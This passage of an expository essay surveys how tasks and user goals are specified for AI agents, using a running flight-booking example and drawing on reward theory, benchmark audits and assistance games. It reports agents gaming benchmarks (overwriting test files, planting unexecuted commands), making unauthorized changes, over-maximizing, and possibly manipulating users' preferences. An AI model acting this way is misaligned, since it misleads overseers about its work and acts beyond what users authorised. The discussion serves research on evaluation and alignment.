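Calling the program Ana's agent requires a relation among the program, the task and Ana, but both models relate only the program and the task. A specification can reasonably leave out the client, as an engineer's drawing of a bridge does. Treating the user as whoever supplies the task when someone applies the theory would perhaps be enough if only one person ever supplied a task, but Ana supplies one and the company supplies another.

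## Tasks as rewards, tests and bounded goals

People who train programs by trial and error usually specify a task as a reward, a number that the program receives after each step. People who compare AI agents specify it as an instruction and a script that checks the result. Hardly anyone writes down a set of desired histories. Some writers on AI safety use "task" more narrowly, for a goal that can be achieved with a limited amount of effort, such as "book this flight" but not "keep Ana's travel costs low".

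### Rewards on single steps

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, stated by Richard Sutton in 2004, that maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined this claim in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They separated the task from the reward a designer uses to convey it to a learning program, so they needed a definition of "task" that doesn't mention reward.

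They offer three. Two of them use the notion of a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state.

- A set of acceptable policies. Any policy in the set will do, and no other will.
- A partial ordering of policies. The designer can rank some above others and leave the rest unranked.
- A partial ordering of histories of a fixed length, including the actions. This can express "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach a halfway point in under twenty".

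The orderings are included because a designer may care about the difference between two failures. If the task is to cross a small grid to a goal square as quickly as possible, it doesn't distinguish walking into a fire from standing still, since neither is optimal. Ana would also care about the difference between failures, because a program that buys nothing leaves her free to find a flight herself, while one that buys C has spent 290 euros of her money.

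Abel and colleagues then ask which of these tasks a Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

"Always take the same action, whichever it is" is one of them. Suppose Ana needs a flight out and a flight back and wants both with the same airline, X or Y, but doesn't mind which. The state records only which leg the program is booking. Let the rewards for booking X and Y be a and b for the outbound leg, and c and d for the return leg.

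| Out | Back | Total reward | Acceptable to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | a + c | yes |
| Y | Y | b + d | yes |
| X | Y | a + d | no |
| Y | X | b + c | no |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with a total of M each, then the other two totals also add up to 2M. Neither can be more than M, so both equal M, and the mixed bookings are optimal too. Even if the acceptable policies have different totals, they can't both score higher than both mixed bookings, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others with the same sum. By the same reasoning, if both acceptable policies are optimal on a trip with ten legs, all 1,024 combinations of the two airlines are optimal.

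The obvious remedy is to give the program a memory. If the state for the return trip includes the airline Ana flew out with, a reward of 1 for a matching return ticket is enough. Reward machines do this systematically by running a small device with a finite number of internal states alongside the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the device as having just enough memory to turn a reward that depends on history back into an ordinary one. Its example is a mining task that gives a reward for gold or platinum only if the agent takes the steps in a prescribed order. This approach still requires someone to know in advance what the device should remember.

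Another defence of the reward hypothesis is that the counterexamples don't express sensible preferences. In one case from Abel and colleagues, an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, and these two policies produce the same outcomes. That answer seems fair, and Goodwin, who judges agents by observable behaviour, would presumably agree.

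It doesn't settle the case of the two airlines, where the outcomes do differ. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the exact condition from the earlier work. A Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth means that the value of later events can't depend on what came before them. Ana's wish to fly home with the airline that took her out violates this axiom, but it isn't irrational.

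It is hard to know how often this matters. Abel and colleagues give a reasonably fast method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. They tested it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose their tasks at random. The method also needs a complete description of the environment, which is a more practical worry. The same task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments although no single reward works in both.

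### Other ways to score a policy

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic, which uses operators such as "always" and "eventually". For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves whether the first formalism can express every ordering of policies that the second can. It concludes that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Five of the formalisms, including reward machines and temporal logic, can each express something that the other four can't.

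A temporal formula is either true or false of a history, so it can't strictly rank three policies when outcomes are deterministic. Goodwin's binary tasks have the same limitation. They can separate flight A from flight C, but they can't also rank "buy nothing" between the two.

Another of their results is that Goodwin's refined version, which assigns a score to every history and averages the scores, can express the goal of making an outcome as likely as possible but not the goal of making it likely enough. Suppose Ana wants at least a 95% chance of being at the dinner and cares about nothing else. Policies with chances of 96% and 99% should then tie, and both should beat a policy with 90%. If every history in which she gets there scores u and every other history scores v, a policy with probability p of getting her there has an average score of v + p(u − v). All three policies tie if u equals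 v, and otherwise the 96% and 99% policies get different scores, so no choice of u and v gives the right ranking.

Several rewards together can express some tasks that a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards, each with a required minimum, picks out that set. For the two airlines, two rewards are enough. The first gives +1 for booking X on the way out and −1 for booking X on the way back, the second reverses the signs, and both totals must be at least 0. Two tickets with the same airline score 0 on both rewards, while any mixture scores −1 on one of them. The proof covers only deterministic policies, and a program that tosses a coin for each leg averages 0 on both rewards and passes, even though it splits the airlines half the time.

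Ana would have to supply a lot of information whichever formalism she used. She would have to know which policies are acceptable before anyone could look for a reward that favours them, and she would usually have to put numbers on things people don't normally price. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on the difficulty of putting "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

### An instruction and a hidden test

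Benchmarks for AI agents specify tasks more practically. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the agent gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It solves the problem if its code passes all the tests, which it can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

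In Goodwin's terms, the script determines the set of desired histories and the instruction only describes it. When the two don't match, the script can accept bad work or reject good work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) express this as two requirements in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the script coincides with success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

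They drew up a checklist from a review of 17 widely used benchmarks, applied it to ten of them, and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven of the ten violated outcome validity, and seven violated task validity.

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38% of the requests are impossible, and leaving the records unchanged counts as success | an agent that does nothing passes 38% |
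| SWE-Lancer | agents can overwrite the test files | an agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | answers can include irrelevant material, and an AI judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

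The airline result is the closest to Ana's case. The impossible requests include changes to non-refundable tickets, where an agent should look up the ticket and refuse the change. An agent that never reads the request leaves the same records as one that refuses it for the right reason. Goodwin would call these tasks achieved by default, and they were common enough for the idle agent to beat one built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

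CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Zhu and colleagues helped to repair, had a flawed script for checking whether an attack had succeeded. The script searched a database's log for a command that attackers use to make the database pause. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran, which raised scores by 32.5 points.

Two audits by OpenAI found more errors in the other direction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, usually tests that require details of one particular solution (35.5%) or check for functions the description doesn't mention (18.8%). In one problem, the tests import a function called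 get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use the same name. In another, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which the auditors chose because a model often failed them. It comes to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Before SWE-bench Verified was released, three experts had checked every problem to remove flaws like these.

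OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that as well. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the audit may have missed some broken ones.

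Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests probably account for some of those passes. The engineers named tests that let incomplete repairs through as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI reviewers did so for 4.1%. Other passes may come from memory. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved a problem whose tests required a parameter that the description doesn't call for, and its written reasoning shows that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes.

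Auditors probably under-count wrong passes in general, because they tend to start from failures, and a pass gives people less reason to look again. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs from five benchmarks, all of which the scripts had scored as failures, so it can't estimate how many passes were wrong. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of physics research tasks, rechecked failed runs and found that its graders had wrongly failed nine of 168.

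For a user, though, a wrong pass may well be the worse error, because it is how Ana would end up with flight C. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that a grader that rejects good work can slow training, while one that accepts bad work may train an agent to produce more of it. The paper doesn't measure either effect, but the reasoning is plausible.

A script can express almost anything that a program can compute from a record of the run, including the two-airline rule. But the user has to state the task a second time, more exactly. SWE-bench uses tests that engineers had already written for their own bug fixes. Ana has only her original sentence, and all three flights satisfy it.

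### Goals that effort can finish

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asks how one could tell an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, to "paint all cars pink" without it filling all the space it could ever reach with pink cars. *Task (AI goal)*, a companion entry on the same website, Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task by this definition, because it sets no limit on space, time or effort.

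"Keep Ana's travel costs low" also fails, though less dramatically. It has no end date and covers every trip she will ever take. A program could always check one more site, rebook a ticket she already has, or talk her out of going. "Book this flight" concerns one seat on one plane, and once the airline confirms it, there seems to be nothing left to do.

The entry explains why an agent may keep working on a goal that looks finished. Its example is the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, which has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then and 0 otherwise. If the broomstick maximizes expected value, it keeps pouring after the cauldron is full and floods the workshop. Its camera could be faulty or its memory false, so its confidence that the cauldron is full never reaches exactly 1, and another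 bucket always raises that confidence slightly.

A booking program could behave in the same way. Suppose each booking has a 2% chance of falling through, independently of the others. With one ticket, the probability that Ana has a seat is 98%. With two it is 99.96%, and with three it is 99.9992%. A program that maximizes this probability, and whose goal ignores the cost of tickets, will always prefer one more ticket.

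One natural response is to subtract the money spent from what the program maximizes. If each extra ticket costs more than the added certainty is worth, the program stops after buying the first. This works for tickets, but the designer again faces the problem of writing a reward, because she has to set a penalty for every kind of effort the program could make, including emails to the airline and hours on a shared computer. The program can use any kind she forgets without penalty.

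Arbital's solution changes the agent's rule for choosing a policy. The broomstick accepts any policy that fills the cauldron with a probability of at least 95%, carries it out, and does no more. Subramani and colleagues proved that no average over histories can express this "likely enough" objective. Whether a goal is bounded therefore depends on the choice rule as well as on which histories count as good. Two programs with the same set of good histories might still behave differently, because one maximizes the probability of a good history and the other accepts any policy that reaches 95%.

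Letting an agent stop at "enough" permits moderation but doesn't require it. According to the entry, a broomstick that floods the workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 95%, and so meets the standard. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives the agent both a lower and an upper limit for the expected total of a measure. For Ana, a range from 95% to 99% would allow one ticket and exclude two. An upper limit on success is odd, though, because it would also exclude a single booking that was certain to hold. Ana objects to the pile of tickets, and the method can handle several measures at once, so it might be better to limit the number of tickets or the total spending.

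Someone still has to decide how much is enough for a bounded goal. Even "keep travel costs low" becomes bounded if Ana changes it to "keep this year's fares under 4,000 euros, with 95% confidence", but only she can decide how much she cares about the cost. A bounded goal can also be the wrong goal, since buying flight C is as limited in time, space and effort as buying flight A.

### Side effects nobody ruled out

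People who ask for a full cauldron normally also want a dry floor, but they rarely mention it. Nearly every errand has unstated conditions like this. Ana doesn't tell the program to leave her hotel reservation alone or to keep her calendar private, because any human assistant would take that for granted.

*HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs that go wrong without any outside attack, classifies several ways an agent can overstep a request. The agent may take the right kind of action but with the wrong account, date or amount. Or it may turn a harmless request into a commitment, as when a user asks it to compare three hotels and it books one.

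*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents make changes the user hasn't authorized. It tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and checked the runs with a fixed program rather than another model. Unauthorized changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. A script that checked only the goal would have missed the changes in those successful runs. Unauthorized changes were most common when the request was ambiguous, but the rate was still 8.4% on clear tasks that contained some other trap. The tasks were built to catch this behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

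To detect such changes, the checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends that a script compare both relevant and irrelevant parts of the environment, including, for example, files the agent should have left alone. The builders of a benchmark can decide in advance which changes to allow. For a real errand, someone would have to decide this for every request, and "change nothing else" is too strict, because buying Ana's ticket also takes a seat off sale, charges her card and puts a receipt in her inbox, none of which she asked for.

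## What the user wants and what the user asks for

Ana has a goal even if she never types a request. Suppose she could see every possible history from now on, including how her evening turns out, and rank them from best to worst. We can treat that ranking as her goal. Histories in which she takes flight A or B and gets to the dinner rank near the top. Those in which she buys nothing and stays at home rank lower, and those in which she pays 290 euros for flight C and still misses the dinner rank lower still.

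The task divides the same histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Some of the acceptable histories are at the top of Ana's ranking and some are at the bottom, so a program can do the task but fail to achieve the goal, as it does by buying C. Ana can also get what she wants without a program doing the task, for example if a friend who is driving to Lisbon offers her a lift.

In *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, Hobbs and Gordon express in logic how people ordinarily reason about goals. One of their rules helps explain the gap between what a user wants and what she asks for. If someone has a goal and believes that something else would bring it about, she will normally want that too, as a subgoal. Ana wants to be at the dinner, believes that a flight on Friday would get her there, and so wants a flight on Friday. She gives the program this subgoal without the goal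 behind it. Her belief is true of A and B but false of C, and her request for "a flight on Friday" doesn't exclude C.

### The request as evidence

Jeffrey Bradshaw, who edited the 1997 collection *Software Agents*, expected agents to infer what people mean from what people tell them. Storing Ana's sentence would satisfy IBM's definition but not Bradshaw's expectation. For that, the program needs something closer to a list of the rankings Ana might have, with a probability for each. Her request then counts as evidence that changes the probabilities. (Whether the program may buy a ticket that doesn't fit her words is a separate matter, which depends on what she has delegated.)

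Suppose half of all travellers to Lisbon have a deadline on the day they name. Of these, 60% give only the day in their request, compared with 90% of the other travellers. Ana gave only the day, so the probability that she has a deadline on Friday is 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4. That is lower than the initial 50%, but still too high to ignore. Flights A and B arrive early enough for most Friday deadlines, while C suits only people who don't mind landing at one in the morning, and it costs the most. The program would therefore have good reason to avoid C even without information about the dinner.

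A user's other remarks and past choices are also evidence of what the user wants. In *UserBench* (2025), a test environment for travel planning, simulated users reveal their preferences indirectly. One who wants direct flights might mention that he keeps his schedule packed and likes to minimize time in transit.

To learn what a user wants from their choices, a program needs a model of how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If β is 0, people choose at random, so their choices carry no information about what they want. If β is very large, they almost always choose the best option. With β at 0.5, a traveller who values one flight at 10 and another at 7 picks the better one about 82% of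 the time, so a single past booking is useful but not conclusive evidence of what the traveller prefers.

Ana's behaviour might fit a person who wants to be at the dinner and usually chooses well, but it would equally fit one who wants to miss it and usually chooses badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second possibility. A program therefore has to start with some assumptions about human error that it can't get from watching Ana.

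### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of inference into a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value θ, which represents what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human learns which one chance has picked.
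2. At each step, both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot chooses its actions without seeing how large the reward was.
4. The world moves to a new state and the players choose again. Both aim for the highest expected total reward.

The model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues includes the user as a player and represents what she wants with a parameter θ, which is hidden from the agent. The models of Goodwin and Wooldridge have neither. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had a hidden goal, but it treated the user as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player so that she could have a reason to teach the agent what she wants.

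The robot always aims to maximize the human's reward, and gets better at this as it learns more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that copies the preferences it observes. Someone's behaviour in the morning may show that she wants coffee, but a useful robot should make her coffee rather than want coffee itself.

In the paper's main example, a human wants paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects her to act this way infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been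 worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and she gains 4.1.

She does best by making one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, while one of each followed by 50 more of each are worth 51, and these totals are equal when θ is 41/92. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92. On her own, she would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. With the robot, her action also serves as a message, so her best choice depends on how the robot will interpret it.

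*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the human's best strategy generally depends on the robot's current belief about her objective. Ana should add "arriving by 19:00" to her request if she thinks the program takes her words literally, but she can leave that out if she thinks it has read her calendar.

This can go wrong when Ana and the program work from different assumptions. Ana may leave out the dinner because she assumes the program checks calendars, while the program operates on the assumption that anyone with a deadline would mention it. Both would be acting sensibly given those assumptions, but the program might still buy C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of strategies as the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. They acknowledge that such coordination is infeasible in practice and leave the problem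 to future work.

Another difficulty is the number of goals a person might have. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments used around ten or fewer possible values of θ, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. That is a large advance, but someone still has to define the space of possible goals.

The game also assumes that the robot is loyal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's ignorance of what the human wants, whereas human employees also have desires of their own. But a booking program designed to earn commissions could know θ perfectly and still sell Ana the wrong ticket.

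Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the game to a robot that acts for several people with different payoffs. They point out that results from voting theory apply, so people may have an incentive to misrepresent what they want. For example, if Ana's employer pays for the ticket and wants the cheapest one, Ana might claim to be busy in the morning to get the later flight.

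### When it pays to ask

In the assistance game, asking a question is one of the robot's possible actions, and no separate rule requires it. Asking is worthwhile when the answer is likely to improve the result by enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

Suppose the booking program has found the dinner in Ana's calendar and ruled out flight C. It still has no information about whether she works on Friday morning. Flight A lands at nine, so she can't take it if she works then. If she is free, she would rather take A because it is cheaper and gives her a day in Lisbon.

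| Ana's Friday morning | Probability | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| at work | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| free | 0.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Expected value | | 6 | 8.2 |

If the program doesn't ask Ana, it should book B. If it asks and she answers correctly, it can always book the flight worth 10, so asking is worth 10 minus the losses it causes. The program should ask if those losses total less than 1.8. They include Ana's time and annoyance, and the risk that seats sell out while the program waits.

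The limit depends on p, the probability the program assigns to Ana working that morning. A is worth 10(1 − p) and B is worth 7 + 3p, so an answer adds 10p or 3(1 − p), whichever is smaller.

| Probability that Ana works | Best flight without asking | Its expected value | Highest cost at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| about 0.23 | A or B | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | B | 8.2 | 1.8 |
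| 0.9 | B | 9.7 | 0.3 |

The answer also has to be reliable. If Ana reads messages in a hurry and answers correctly only 90% of the time, the expected value after asking falls from 10 to 9.42, and the limit falls from 1.8 to 1.22.

The more worrying case is p = 0. If the program's model leaves out the possibility that Ana works on Friday, the program assigns no value to asking, however much is at stake. The same happens with the dinner if the program's list of possible goals doesn't include evening deadlines. Uncertainty leads a program to ask only about possibilities already in its model.

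### How language-model agents handle gaps

Two experiments from 2026 tested what current agents do when a request leaves something out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could fully or mostly complete and used a language model to identify the pieces of information in each prompt. They deleted one or two pieces and ran the agents again. In some runs, the agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the deleted details.

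On 100 tasks from a tool-use benchmark, altered to leave out information, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47%, compared with 100% on the original versions. When it could ask questions, it passed 78%. GPT-5.2 went from 42% without questions to 74% with them, and Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 65%. A pass means at least one success in three attempts. The initial drop is partly due to how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, since for half of them every trial run had failed without the missing information. The recovery is more informative because it shows that agents can often identify what is missing and use the answer, though none of these three regained its original score.

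Pu and colleagues also varied how much of a burden questions would seem to place on the user. When the prompt described a user ready to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials, and the average share of subgoals it achieved was 25.6 points higher than in runs without questions. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and the share rose by 16.7 points. It asked fewer than half as many questions in the second case but gained more from each, which is roughly what it should do according to the calculation for Ana.

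Agents seem to take little account of how much damage a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for managing computer systems, and varied the clarity of the intent, the clarity of the target and the damage an error could do. Unclear targets led agents to act on the wrong thing, while signs of greater potential damage had only a weak effect.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of information. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is what the agent needs to know to produce it, and the constraints are limits on what the agent may do. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks and six other versions, each with one kind of information ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), and ran every combination of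 task version, model and harness three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Huang and colleagues scored completion and compliance with the constraints separately, and counted a run as a success only if it passed both. Agents' questions got no reply. To estimate what replies might have achieved, they replaced the score of each run that contained a question with the same system's average score on the complete version.

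| Version of the request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
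| constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row resembles flight C. Agents finished the work about as often as with a complete request, but every finished run broke a limit that the request hadn't mentioned. Answering questions would have helped little, because agents seldom asked any. A missing goal tends to stop the work, which gives an agent a reason to ask, but the work can look finished even when a constraint is missing.

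The zero needs careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues scored agents against limits the agents hadn't been told about. It may have been reasonable to expect agents to guess some of these limits, such as staying away from password files, but not others. The result shows that agents don't reliably supply missing constraints, but it doesn't show how often a careful human would have done better.

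The two experiments also seem to disagree about vague wording. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" can be especially harmful because agents confidently guess wrong, whereas a complete omission may prompt them to ask. Huang and colleagues found that missing information led to lower success than ambiguous information for all three kinds of information, but their agents got no replies. In the estimates with replies, agents do better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, which fits what Pu and colleagues observed.

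### Goals that Ana hasn't settled

In these experiments, the experimenters started with a complete version of the task and then removed part of it. The assistance game similarly assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) also makes this assumption, since its agent is told to revise a travel specification for a user whose preferences are "fixed but hidden".

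Travellers often don't have a complete idea of what they want. The participants in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) struggled to make precise requests while their intentions were still unclear. Ana may not know whether she would rather have a free day in Lisbon or a quiet morning at home, because she has never had to choose.

*AcCoRD* (2026) includes preferences that form only once the agent brings up a relevant fact. The agent can't elicit them by asking directly, because the user doesn't have them yet. Ana might have no answer to "Do you mind where the airport is?" but care a great deal once she sees that one flight lands an hour from the city. The program would do better to show her two itineraries than to ask about her preferences in general.

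Goals can also conflict. Under Hobbs and Gordon's definitions, a person can pursue two goals that defeat each other, like a student who studies for an exam and then spends the night before it drinking. If Ana wants both to save money and to arrive rested, the program can collect a lot of information about each wish and still be unable to determine which flight to buy. The definitions also allow a person to have a goal without knowing it.

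### The pointers problem

Ana's ranking may also depend on things that neither she nor the program can observe. John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI might try to learn someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. Suppose one of those worlds contains a genocide in a country she knows little about. She probably won't notice it in the pictures, so she'll rank that world about level with a similar one without a genocide, although she would prefer the second.

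Wentworth describes human values as a function of "latent variables", the things in a person's picture of the world that she doesn't observe directly. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes from this that an AI that relies only on people's rankings will optimize their estimates of what they value, so suffering that nobody can see won't count.

This could happen on a small scale with Ana's trip. She wants, among other things, her friends to be glad she came. If they are only being polite, she may never find out, but she would still rank that evening below one when they meant it. Goodwin's tasks can't express this difference, because it lies only in the hidden part of a history. Her ranking therefore has to cover complete histories, including the hidden parts, while any check on the program can use only what someone observes.

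Another difficulty arises when Ana's concepts don't match the program's. Suppose she asks for "the nice airline I flew with last year", but that airline has since merged with a budget carrier, which kept the airline's name and replaced its planes and crews. The program's data lists brands, operators and aircraft, and it isn't obvious which of these she means. She may not have a definite answer either, because she thought of the airline as one thing. The program needs something in its own model of the world to represent what she cares about, and her words don't fully determine what that should be.

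For an ordinary flight, these problems are usually manageable. Ana will know by Friday evening whether she got to the dinner, and "arrives by 19:00" is a reasonable substitute for most of what she wants. Such substitutes are less reliable when the user can't check the result. If a program chooses her medical insurance, for instance, she could be satisfied for years before she discovers what the policy doesn't cover.

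### The case against fixed preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, partly because people's preferences can have gaps. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She might not prefer either country to the other, yet not regard them as equally good. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

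Their second reason is that people construct preferences from values and reasons when they need them. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options separately by each thing she cares about, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as she can, and decides. Ana might compare the flights by price, comfort and time with her friends, and weigh these differently on a work trip. If the program has only a record that she chose B last time, without her reasons, it can't predict what she would choose in new circumstances.

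Third, preferences change. When Ana changes her mind because she has learned something, the program could aim for what she would want if she were better informed. This doesn't help when her values themselves change, because neither the old values nor the new ones need be better informed. The program may also influence the change, which is a danger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that maximizes reward across many requests has an incentive to get the user to make requests that are easier to satisfy. For example, a booking program might persuade Ana that she doesn't enjoy dinners.

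One proposal is that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their role. For a general assistant, these would come from the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants, respects the values behind a request, and helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a single reward function can be adequate in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as travel planning. They also say that an assistant trained to meet the standards they propose would still have to learn each user's preferences. The best reply to them is therefore that their proposal changes what the program should do with Ana's goal but still needs an account of that goal.

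That account needs only a partial ranking that holds when Ana makes the request and that she can revise. This is enough to rule out flight C but may not be enough to choose between A and B. If Ana can't say which is better, more calculation won't help, and the program should show her both.

The objection is stronger for a program that manages all of Ana's travel for ten years. By then she may have different friends and less patience for airports, partly because of trips the program chose. Her ranking from the first year would be a poor guide to the tenth, and the program couldn't simply use her latest ranking instead if its own choices had helped to shape it.

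## What it means for a program to have a goal

Like Ana, the program that sells her flight C may have a goal. People mean at least four things when they say a program has a goal: the purpose its designer built it for, a description stored in its memory, the purpose that best predicts what it does, or the result its behaviour would adjust to produce if its actions had different effects. These four are often the same, but when they differ, the explanation of why the program bought C depends on which one Ana means.

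### The designer's purpose

Under Maes's definition, if the company built a booking program to earn commissions, the program's goal is to earn commissions. This definition is easy to apply when one person designed the program and wrote down what it was for. It also allows for malfunctions. If an engineer means to write a program that buys the cheapest seat, but it sorts the fares in the wrong order and buys the most expensive one, its goal is still to buy the cheapest seat, though it fails to achieve it.

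But the design document doesn't help predict that program's next purchase. The account is also unclear when designers disagree, for example if the sales department wants commissions and the engineer who writes the ranking wants satisfied travellers. Like Franklin and Graesser's explanation of where software gets its goals, the account assumes that the designer succeeded. But people who train a program by trial and error choose only its reward, and the program may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

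### A task in the program's memory

Goodwin describes "deliberative" agents, which plan using an internal model of the world. Their memory consists of a model of the sensors, a model of how the world responds to commands, an estimate of the current state, a plan, some working memory and a task. The stored task has the same form as any other task in his framework, and the agent uses it to judge its plans. The agent predicts that a plan will succeed from a starting state if every future its model allows begins with a stretch that is desired under the stored task.

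For what he calls simple deliberative agents, Goodwin adds a condition that must hold in every state the memory can take:

internalState.task = θTask

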